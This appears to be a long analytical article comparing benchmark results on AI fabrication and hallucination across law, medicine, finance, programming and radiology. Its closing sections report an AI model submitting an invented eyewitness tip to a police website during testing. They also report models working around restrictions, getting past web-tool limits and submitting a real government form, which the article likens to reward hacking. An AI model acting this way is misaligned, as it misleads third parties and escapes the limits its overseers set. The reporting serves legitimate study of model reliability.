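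The overall grades show the same split. Akarajaradwong and colleagues graded the models with the Thai bar exam's marking scheme, which runs from 0 to 10. Access to search raised the scores of 27 models, by up to 2.6 points, and slightly lowered those of the other six. Five of the six rarely or never searched. The sixth, Pathumma, searched about three times per question but could not use what it found.

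Real citations did not guarantee right answers. In another part of the test, the researchers gave each model the sections that the court had applied, so it did not have to find them. The commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers and a different result in the rest.

### When none of the available authorities fits

A search tool can also return several real cases, none of which supports the point. Demir's test covers this situation in 1,670 of its 5,314 questions, where every listed holding is wrong and the right response is "none of these". Choosing a holding anyway is a milder failure than inventing a case, but in a brief it would mean citing a real case for a point it does not support.

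| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62% | 7% |
| Mistral Small | 65% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% |

Jev, in the first row, is a decision model, like the one that Demir used to check Gemini's answers. It was so cautious that it turned down a correct holding about a quarter of the time. The six below it are ordinary language models. They rarely turned down a correct holding, but when no correct one was available, all except Gemini chose a wrong one more than half the time.

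Accuracy on the standard version of the test, where the right holding is always listed, is a poor predictor of how often a model chooses a wrong holding when the right one is removed. Perplexity's pplx-decider, another decision model, scored 88.1% on the standard version and Gemini scored 88.2%. With the right holding removed, pplx-decider chose a wrong one 57% of the time and Gemini did so 38% of the time.

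The models tested were mostly small and cheap. Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning settings and made them reply with a single letter, so larger models with time to reason may do better. A third of the questions also had no right answer, and nobody has measured how common such questions are in legal practice. If they made up one question in 20, Gemini's 38% error rate on them would mean about two wrong citations in every 100 questions, in addition to its errors on the other 95.

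Accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but raised the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is 9.7 extra checks per 100 questions to prevent 9 wrong citations. The added caution is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unneeded check, and it is far worse for a lawyer facing a fine like Schwartz's.

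### Lawyers on the same questions

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compares AI products with lawyers on legal research. Large law firms contributed 200 questions typical of their daily work, along with reference answers. In July 2025, the testers gave the questions to ChatGPT and three specialised legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Practising lawyers answered the same questions within two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them.

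The AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and the lawyers scored 71%. On a combined score for accuracy, source quality and writing quality, the products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised products but scored six points below their average for the quality of its sources.

Graders gave up to three points per answer and took one off a correct answer that had small errors or omissions, so an accuracy of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was false. Vals AI suspects that the lawyers lost points for brevity. The lawyers scored 18% on the question of whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organisations because they left out most of the exceptions, while every AI product scored at least 80%. The lawyers had fewer answers that earned no points.

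The lawyers did better than the AI products on questions that assumed some professional knowledge. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognised that it was about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products treated it as a question about real estate or missed the right provision, and scored between 3% and 80%.

The comparison has some limits as a test of AI in general. Companies could withdraw before publication, and some withdrew from the legal research part of an earlier study. The questions also named the jurisdiction to search, which removed a common source of error. The scores do not separate invented sources from weak ones, so the study gives no fabrication rate for either side.

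A little evidence shows how lawyers' citation errors differ from models'. In the briefs from before ChatGPT, Liu and colleagues found 17 slips that the lawyers had missed. Three were wrong volume numbers, such as 624 for 642, and most of the others were misspelt names and small misquotations. Even with a wrong volume number, a reader can usually find the case the lawyer meant, which is impossible with an invented case such as *Varghese*. A strict count would still class both errors as fabrications, because a citation with the wrong volume number doesn't lead to the named case.

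### Whole assignments

Law firms might give AI systems much more than research questions. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has built a benchmark from complete assignments. In one sample task, the system gets contracts from a company that is up for sale and has to write a report on which of them a change of owner would affect. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks like this from 24 areas of practice.

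Three AI judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria, and it earns credit from a judge only by meeting every one. There is also a check against the source documents. A single material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the score for the whole task to zero. In early December 2026 the results included these:

| System | Full credit | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
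|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Qwen4 Max | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

A system can score low for full credit while rarely hallucinating. Astra for Law, OpenAI's legal system, had about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks, so hallucinations can have lowered its full-credit score by at most about three percentage points. It lost the rest by missing criteria. It met 94.4% of them, but if a task had 27 independent criteria, a system that met each one at that rate would meet all of them only 21% of the time.

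By contrast, Muse Spark, from Meta, met more of the criteria and had more material hallucinations than any other system in the top 15. A partner who read one of its reports for completeness would be impressed, but the report would probably contain at least one seriously misleading statement.

Claude Fable 5.2 invented one Thai statute section in 4,940 when working from memory, yet it produced an average of three material hallucinations for every four of these tasks, even with the documents provided. The results are compatible because a material hallucination can be a false statement about a real contract, and a long report contains many statements that could be false. A firm would therefore learn little about the accuracy of Fable's reports from its record on citations.

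These scores can't show a trend yet. When the benchmark first appeared in July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led, earning full credit on 14.2% of tasks. That version used a single judge and had no separate hallucination check, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing its scores with the later ones. Vals AI also runs Harvey's benchmark, with different software and grading, and gives the same warning about its own results.

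## Whether the same models fabricate in other professions

Legal tests can't show how well a model will perform in a hospital pharmacist's or bank analyst's work. The most direct way to find out is to give the same models questions from several fields, with the same instructions and grading.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 short questions. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers checked that they were hard enough by trying them on models from many companies. The models had to answer without consulting outside sources and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

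One sample question asks which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a real case from 1963. The answer is Faulkner County. The test counts wrong answers of all kinds, including ordinary mistakes about a real case, such as "Polk County", so it measures fabrication only indirectly. Still, a model that makes this mistake lacks the fact and answers anyway, as happened in *Varghese*.

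A second model grades the answers. If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, then:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

guessing rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it is right and wrong equally often, or if it abstains on every question. When the test first appeared, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

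### Knowing less and guessing more

Missing knowledge and guessing combine in a simple way to produce wrong answers:

share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The guessing rate is the share of the remaining questions (1 − accuracy) that it answers wrongly. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a guessing rate of 26%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a guessing rate of 81%. The table gives the share of all questions that each model answers wrongly, along with the shares for two imaginary models that combine one model's accuracy with the other's guessing rate.

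| | Guesses like Haiku (26%) | Guesses like GPT-5 (81%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows as much as Haiku (16%) | 22% | 68% |
| Knows as much as GPT-5 (39%) | 16% | 49% |

GPT-5 knew more than twice as many of the answers as Haiku but also gave more than twice as many wrong ones. If it had guessed as rarely as Haiku, its wrong answers would have fallen by two thirds, to 16% of the questions. To reach 16% through knowledge alone, while still guessing on 81% of the questions it couldn't answer, it would have needed to know about 80% of the answers.

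The current version of the test, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it leaves out questions that had become too easy and all those published with the first version, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

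Fable got 68% of the questions right, so its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's guessing rate of 11% and its net score imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable answered more questions correctly but made more than four times as many errors. The drawback of Carbon's caution is that it gave no complete answer to more than a third of the questions.

The guessing rate can also fall sharply from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only four percentage points.

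### Whether guessing varies by field

A model's knowledge differs by field, but how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer might not. If that rate were the same everywhere, a pharmacist could use the rate measured on legal questions and would only have to find out how well the model knew her drugs. If the rate also varied by field, she could get neither number from a legal study.

When their benchmark launched, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 did best in business, and xAI's Grok 4 did best in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller xAI model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science.

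Uneven knowledge would produce this pattern. Even if each model had a fixed guessing rate, its net score would rise and fall with its accuracy, and the leader could change from field to field. But uneven guessing could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 50% of business questions right and 20% wrong, and 40% of health questions right and 10% wrong. Its net score is 30 in both fields, although its guessing rate is 40% in business and 17% in health.

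The published results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Artificial Analysis shows its field results as a chart of net scores, coloured from the worst model in each field to the best. The chart doesn't give accuracy and guessing separately. Because each field has its own colour scale, it also can't show whether models are worse at law than at health. Even the raw scores would be doubtful evidence of that, because the question-writing agent may have found harder questions in one field than in another.

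Anyone can run the published sample of questions, but it is too small to support conclusions about single fields. The first version's sample had 600 questions, about 100 per field on average, and Jackson and colleagues warn against drawing such conclusions from it. If a model failed to answer 70 of 100 health questions correctly and guessed on half of those 70, its guessing rate would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Artificial Analysis could settle the matter by publishing accuracy and guessing rates for each field from the data behind the chart.

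### Answers with sources in four fields

Professionals often want an explanation with sources, which gives a model far more room to invent things than a one-word answer does. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models on such requests in law, medicine and academic research, and also tested them on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues used to test the commercial research tools. The medical questions come from published guidelines, including those from Britain's NICE. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, half of them with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30.

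Each conversation had three rounds, with another model asking the user's follow-up questions. In the three fields other than programming, the tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim. GPT-5-mini then checked up to five claims from each answer by searching the web and opening the sources, including PDFs. A claim failed if the source did not exist as cited or did not fully support it. For example, one model cited the real SimpleQA paper but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the test's questions must have answers that will not change.

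The failure rates are high partly because Fan and colleagues set out to write hard questions and partly because the checking was strict enough to fail a claim for a wrong year in a citation. The table shows the two models they tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
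| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

The programming column gives the share of answers with at least one fault, such as a call to a function that does not exist. The other columns give the share of claims that failed.

Models that did badly in law usually did badly in research, medicine and programming too. Fan and colleagues tested 15 models or settings without search, from six developers. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The rank correlations calculated from the published rates are 0.95 between law and research, 0.88 between law and medicine, and 0.86 between law and programming.

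These correlations are the best evidence so far that unreliability carries over from one profession to another, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Six of the 15 entries are versions of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, and the small, cheap versions do worse at everything. A single checking model also judged all four fields, so any bias it had for or against a particular model's style would affect the results in each. There are also exceptions, such as DeepSeek's reasoning model, which was ninth of the 15 in law and last in programming.

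The correlations reflect how the models rank, not how often they fail. Without search, all 15 models failed less often in law than in research or medicine, with average failure rates of about 55% in law and 88% in each of the other two. A model's failure rate on legal questions would have been far too low an estimate of its failure rate on medical guidelines.

This doesn't show that models are better at law, because many of the legal questions resemble bar exam questions, which concern settled rules that appear in many textbooks. The research questions often call for details that appear only in the full text of a paper. Fan and colleagues suggest that papers' titles are much more common on the web than their detailed contents, so a model may well be able to identify a paper without being able to report its findings.

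The results with search support this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 failed almost twice as often in medicine as in law when it worked from memory, but slightly less often in medicine when it could search. If something about medical questions made the model careless, search should not have closed the gap. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking also improved greatly in medicine and research but not in law, where its failure rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, a small difference that could be due to chance. Claude's advantage with search may come partly from its choice of sources. It cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers, whose PDFs the models could not open from the links they found.

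### Invented references in research answers

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the source was faulty and how often it failed to support the claim. Many claims had both problems.

| Model | Source did not exist as cited | Source did not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
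| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

The first column is the study's closest measure of how often the models fabricated academic references. It is an upper limit because it also counts real papers cited with a wrong author or date. Two leading models of late 2025 often gave faulty references when they worked from memory, and search removed most of these errors. As Naboulsi's results had already suggested, models also invent sources outside law.

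Search did much less to prevent unsupported claims than to prevent fabricated references. With search, nearly all the papers GPT-5.2 Thinking cited existed, but about half of its claims still went beyond what those papers supported. A scientist who checked only that each reference was real would have missed most of the failures. The Thai legal results had a similar gap between how often citations were real and how often answers were right.

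Models also repeat faulty references later in a conversation, because their earlier answers become part of the input. In research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the faulty references in the first answer reappeared in later ones, depending on the model. Failure rates rose from round to round in law, medicine and research, but fell in programming. Fan and colleagues think they fell because programming conversations tend to start with a broad request and narrow to fixing a single function, which leaves less to invent.

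### Rare facts and invented ones

Because the fields in the main test differ in difficulty, Fan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to see whether the field itself matters. They wrote 350 short questions about art, geography, history, science and academic research. In art and research, they used the same question templates for items that did not exist and for real but little-known ones, such as a painting from a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations.

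Hallucination depended on whether the item existed, and there was no sign that it depended on the field. Models tended to guess about obscure real items and decline to answer about fictitious ones, perhaps because the training text contains a few traces of a real painting and none of a fictitious one. This fits Anthropic's finding that a half-familiar name can switch off a model's default of declining to answer.

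This gives some support to the idea that the guessing rate depends on the model rather than the field, but there were only 50 questions of each kind. With samples that small, a difference of 15 percentage points between two fields could easily go unnoticed. The five fields also didn't include law or medicine.

The result also gives lawyers only limited reassurance, because each question about a fictitious item named it, which gave the model an unfamiliar name to respond to. Schwartz named no case when he asked ChatGPT for authorities. Naboulsi found that fabrications were most common where no real source existed, the opposite of what Fan and colleagues found. A model may be good at recognising made-up items in a question and still fabricate an answer when a user asks for something that doesn't exist.

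The programming results allow a comparison of common and rare material within one field. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 gave faulty answers to 29% of requests for Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, and to 62% of requests for Elixir, which is much less common. Dahl and colleagues found the same difference between familiar and obscure material in Supreme Court cases.

### Reading chest X-rays

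Answering questions about medical guidelines is much like legal research, since both depend on texts. Reading an X-ray is different because the model has the evidence in front of it and has to describe it. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave 856 chest X-rays to six models that accept images. They asked each model to describe all the findings, say whether a particular finding was present, and suggest possible diagnoses. Software then compared the 15,408 outputs with labels drawn from the radiologists' reports.

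Between 62% and 82% of each model's outputs contained an error. These figures include missed findings as well as invented ones, so they are not fabrication rates. About 50% of the individual errors were inventions and 30% were omissions. The X-rays of healthy chests contained no finding to miss, so any error the software detected in those cases must be an invention.

| Model | Outputs with an error, all X-rays | Outputs with an error, normal X-rays |
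|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 89.1% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 43.4% |

Qwen2-VL has the worst overall rate, but on normal X-rays it invented findings less often than any other model that writes its own text. This comparison excludes BiomedCLIP, which only picks labels from a fixed list. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash look equally reliable in the first column, but the second shows that Gemini is much more likely to report disease in a healthy patient. A hospital that wanted to avoid fabrications would choose a different model from one that wanted to avoid missed diagnoses.

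The type of request affected the error rate even more than the choice of model. GPT-5.1 made errors in 87% of its full descriptions, 97% of its lists of possible diagnoses and 30% of its answers about a particular finding. The figure for diagnoses is hard to interpret, because a doctor who lists possible diagnoses also names conditions that the patient turns out not to have. Wang and Li acknowledge that asking for possible diagnoses may invite speculation.

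The error rates for questions about particular findings can instead make a model look better than it is. The finding was present in 79% of those questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had error rates of almost exactly 21%. When Wang and Li gave equal weight to findings that were present and absent, both models did about as well as a coin toss. GPT-5.1 had a higher error rate, at 30%, but scored much better on the balanced measure, at 74%.

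The models tended to invent common findings, such as cloudy areas in the lung, and to miss rare ones. They missed 75% of fractures. Dahl and colleagues found a similar pattern in law, where models named a few famous justices too often when asked who wrote an opinion. In both fields, a model without a good answer seems to give one that is common in its training data.

False information in a question can also mislead models in medicine, as it did in law when they accepted dissents that nobody had written. Fan and colleagues cite a study by Omar and colleagues, which found that language models supporting clinical decisions were highly vulnerable to attacks designed to make them hallucinate. Making the models' choice of words less random did not significantly reduce the errors.

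### Financial training that made a model invent figures

The bank analyst is in a better position than Schwartz because she gives the model the accounts she wants summarised, but the summary could still include figures that aren't in them. A bank might try to prevent this by using a model that has been fine-tuned, or given extra training, on financial text. Li and Liu (2026) tested whether this helps in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*.

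They started with Mistral-7B, a small, openly available model, and trained one version on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. A second version also learned from 500 examples about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises. All the versions then summarised the same 240 financial texts, 80 of which came from real companies' annual reports.

| Version | Summaries with an invented sum of money |
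|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% |
| Trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing | 82.5% |
| Trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing | 64.6% |
| Trained on 3,500 examples of writing, concepts and calculation | 90.8% |

Li and Liu added the third row as a control to test whether the amount of training was to blame. Training on more financial writing did not raise the rate further, so the calculation and concept examples seem to have caused the additional harm. The control's rate may be lower partly because that version sometimes repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, leaving less room for invented figures.

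The difference was largest for texts that contained no sums of money. The original model invented a sum in 0.8% of its summaries of these texts, while the fine-tuned versions did so in 90% to 100%. Some figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", recurred in summaries of unrelated texts. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to include large sums of money in financial summaries, but not to take them from the source text.

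Brief fine-tuning changed how readily the model made up figures in its summaries, even though the input contained all the information it needed. Whether a model fabricates can therefore depend on what its developers trained it to write. The test texts were all financial, however, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned versions would also invent a drug dose in a medical summary. The training may have made the model more likely to fabricate in every field, or only in some, in which case one model could have very different fabrication rates in two fields.

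Mistral-7B is a small and fairly old model, and Li and Liu's training was cheap. A large developer would probably notice if a model put the same $3.3 billion figure into unrelated summaries. Specialist training can help a little, as it did with the Thai legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash, but the finance result shows that training a model for a profession does not necessarily make it safer there.

### Rates that do not compare

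These results can't be used to compare how often models fabricate in medicine and in finance, because they measure different things.

| Work | What the percentage is a share of | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions in six fields | Questions | A wrong answer |
| Explanations in law, medicine and research | Claims | A faulty source, or one that does not fully support the claim |
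| Programming | Whole answers | At least one nonexistent package, function or similar item |
| Chest X-rays | Whole outputs | At least one invented or missed finding |
| Financial summaries | Whole summaries | At least one invented sum of money |

A comparison between professions can change depending on whether failures are counted per claim or per answer. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 44.8% of claims in law and 25.7% of answers in programming. If a legal answer contained five claims that failed independently, about 95% of legal answers would include at least one failure. If a programming answer contained five items that failed independently, its 25.7% rate would be equivalent to about 6% per item. The true figures depend on how failures cluster, but the gap between the two fields is probably much wider than the gap between the published percentages.

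The choice of questions matters as much. Jackson and colleagues filtered out easy questions, and Fan and colleagues looked for obscure material, so neither set of rates shows how often a working professional would receive a wrong answer. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) instead read 800 answers from real conversations between people and chatbots from April to August 2023. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers and in 60% of those about mathematics and numbers. Their definition included replies that ignored the question, and 157 answers, or about 20%, contradicted known facts. Those models are out of date, but the spread between topics shows how much an average depends on what people ask. Two hospitals using the same model could see different error rates because one's pharmacists ask more questions about doses.

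## Whether fabrication goes with failure at other kinds of task

A hospital might also want a model to diagnose patients or fill in forms on a website. The evidence so far indicates that a test of factual recall can't replace tests of other abilities, because models that invent facts aren't necessarily poor at reasoning or carrying out tasks.

### Overall ability and guessing

In 2025 Artificial Analysis combined ten tests of science, mathematics, programming and other skills into a score it calls the Intelligence Index. Jackson and colleagues compared this score with their own results and found that a high score did not reliably predict either wide factual knowledge or a low guessing rate. OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but guessed so often that its net score for factual reliability was poor. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that trailed the leaders on many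 tests, had a better net score than Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K2 Thinking. Larger openly available models got more facts right but did not consistently guess less.

Noise in one of the tests is unlikely to explain why they disagree. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on its published questions with their net scores on its private ones and found a correlation of 0.991. A model's net score on one set of such questions therefore predicts its net score on another very well.

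Differences in scoring may explain part of the mismatch. The 2025 index included Humanity's Last Exam, which gives no credit for "I don't know". Guessing more often could therefore raise a model's index score while lowering its net score for factual reliability.

Newer models show a similar split. Claude Fable 5.1 has the best factual recall, but its scores imply a guessing rate of about 69%, far above Gemini 4 Carbon's. Cohere's Command A+ has the third-lowest rate, at 14%. Carbon is both very capable and cautious, but capability alone doesn't make a model cautious.

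### Diagnosing difficult cases

Medical diagnosis takes both knowledge and reasoning. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents play members of a medical team discussing a patient. *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) explains how the system is tested. It first receives a short case summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order a medical test or commit to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" program answers from the full case record, and makes up a realistic result if the record doesn't contain the medical test. Another program then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

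MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and generalist physicians 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials but worked alone. Hospitals usually give cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams, and MAI-DxO's lead over them would probably be smaller.

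The underlying models' results matter more for the link with fabrication. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* gives 78.9% for GPT-5 with only a short prompt, so Microsoft's system added about four percentage points. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a guessing rate of 81% on Jackson and colleagues' questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also guessed often on those questions, diagnosed only 46.4% of the difficult cases without Microsoft's system. Two models with a strong tendency to guess therefore differed by more than 30 points at diagnosis, though the two sets of tests may have used different settings or versions of the models.

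A high diagnostic score also does not show that a model avoids fabrication. The test rewards a correct diagnosis, so a system that admitted it did not know would score no better than one that named the wrong disease. MAI-DxO missed the right diagnosis in about 51 of the 304 difficult cases. A model can also give invented reasons for a correct diagnosis, and the score would not reveal this.

A model that habitually guesses can still do well at diagnosis, partly because it doesn't have to answer at once. If it guesses that a patient has an infection and the blood test comes back clear, it can drop the idea, and the wrong guess has led only to an extra test. In *Mata*, the lawyers put ChatGPT's early guess in a brief without verifying it.

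### What an outside check changes

Mathematics has an even stricter check. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The proof passed Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and from results already proved. If a model cites a theorem that doesn't exist, the mathematical equivalent of *Varghese*, Lean rejects the proof within seconds.

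Such a check changes when guessing is worthwhile. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, a model that loses nine points for an error should guess only if it is at least 90% sure. With a perfect check, a wrong guess costs only the effort of making and checking it. Let c be the chance that an attempt is right, V the value of a right answer, and k the cost of making and checking an attempt. Then guessing pays if:

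c > k/V

If a right answer earns 1 point and each attempt deducts 0.001 points, an attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 0.1%. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. In that setting, a model that abstained whenever it was unsure would be less useful than one that kept guessing.

A finished proof is weak evidence of how often the model would fabricate if nobody checked, because the proof may have come after hundreds of failed attempts full of invented lemmas, or after none.

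Few checks are perfect. Suppose a check passes every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. Among answers that pass, the share that is right is c/(c + (1 − c)f):

| Chance that an attempt is right | Check passes 1% of wrong answers | Passes 10% | Passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% |

A weak check does little to improve the answers of a model that guesses wildly. Trying again until something passes does not help, because wrong answers also get more chances to pass. The second model that Demir used to check legal citations let through half of the wrong ones, so the last column roughly describes it. Schwartz's check was to ask ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. If it would have answered yes whether or not the case was real, f was 100% and he learned nothing from the check.

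How much a check proves also depends on what it covers. Looking up a citation does not show that the case supports the argument. A blood test can be wrong, or its result can fit several diseases. Even when Lean checks a proof, a person has to confirm that the statement in the program is the conjecture mathematicians had in mind.

### Accuracy and consistency

Whether retrying helps also depends on how a model's failures are spread across tasks, which an average score doesn't show. For example, two agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser) could both succeed 80% of the time. Agent A might always succeed on 80 of 100 tasks and always fail on the other 20, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task.

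| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks done correctly five times out of five | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks done correctly at least once in five tries | 80% | 99.97% |

A mathematician with a proof checker should choose B, because it will almost certainly succeed if it keeps trying. A hospital that has an agent reorder the same drugs every week, without anyone checking the orders, should choose A, provided it finds out which tasks A gets wrong. A's failures are predictable, so people can do those 20 tasks themselves.

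Telling the two agents apart reliably requires comparing repeated runs of a test task by task, rather than comparing their totals. Jackson and colleagues ran their benchmark ten times on a sample of models and found that the net scores barely moved, but with thousands of questions a total can stay steady while many individual answers change.

Nor does consistency guarantee truth, as the errors that slipped past Dahl and colleagues' self-contradiction test show.

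Any harm an agent does while completing a task also matters. Artificial Analysis' AutomationBench-AA test measures the share of each task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking set limits on its behaviour. An agent that filled in a form perfectly but sent it to the wrong place could get full marks if it were scored on task completion alone.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, during an internal test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message through a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model's task was to think up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and perform them. The message claimed that the writer recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says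 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect.

The tip ended up in spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to send forms.

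Haiku 4.5 could answer few of the questions in Jackson and colleagues' test, but it rarely guessed. The researchers had suggested that such models might be especially suitable for work with outside tools, because a model that can detect when it lacks an answer can look it up. In Philadelphia, however, Haiku 4.5 invented an eyewitness while using a tool.

A model that rarely guesses on short factual questions can still fabricate in other tasks, as Haiku did here, though one incident can't show how often it does this.

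### Whether the tip and the fake citation are the same fault

The tip resembles *Varghese* in that both follow the usual form of the real thing without any fact behind them. "Matching the description" is a stock phrase in witness statements, much as "925 F.3d" is in citations. More training text would not have helped with the tip, because the model had no observations of that street to draw on.

Schwartz, however, wanted real cases, so any invented case was a false answer. Haiku had to produce examples, and making up a witness is a reasonable way to produce an example of a tip. Anthropic reads the transcript as showing that the model was creating sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change this reading. The form gives some support to it, because Haiku left the name and contact fields blank even though the message asked the police to get in touch.

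On that reading, the text would have been harmless in a chat window, and the mistake was sending it through a live website. It was still a fabrication in effect, because anyone at the police department who read it would have taken it for a real person's account. But even a model with perfectly calibrated confidence in its factual answers could mistake a live form for an exercise. Rewarding "I don't know" on factual tests, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would not obviously prevent that.

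Anthropic's remedies deal more with what its models do than with what they know. It cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, tightened the limits on web tools and added automatic detection. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), the detection blocked all the reported cases when Anthropic tried it on them. This is only weak evidence that it would block new ones.

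A model that invents a legal case when it can't find one carries on where it should stop, which may link fabrication to other kinds of failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip along with cases in which models exploited a software flaw, worked around restrictions on data or got past limits on a web tool. Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In one case, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real form when the copy became unavailable.

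The iXBT article compares the persistence to reward hacking, in which a model meets the formal measure of success in a way its developers did not intend. Guessing on a test that doesn't penalise errors also fits that description, so similar training incentives could encourage both behaviours.

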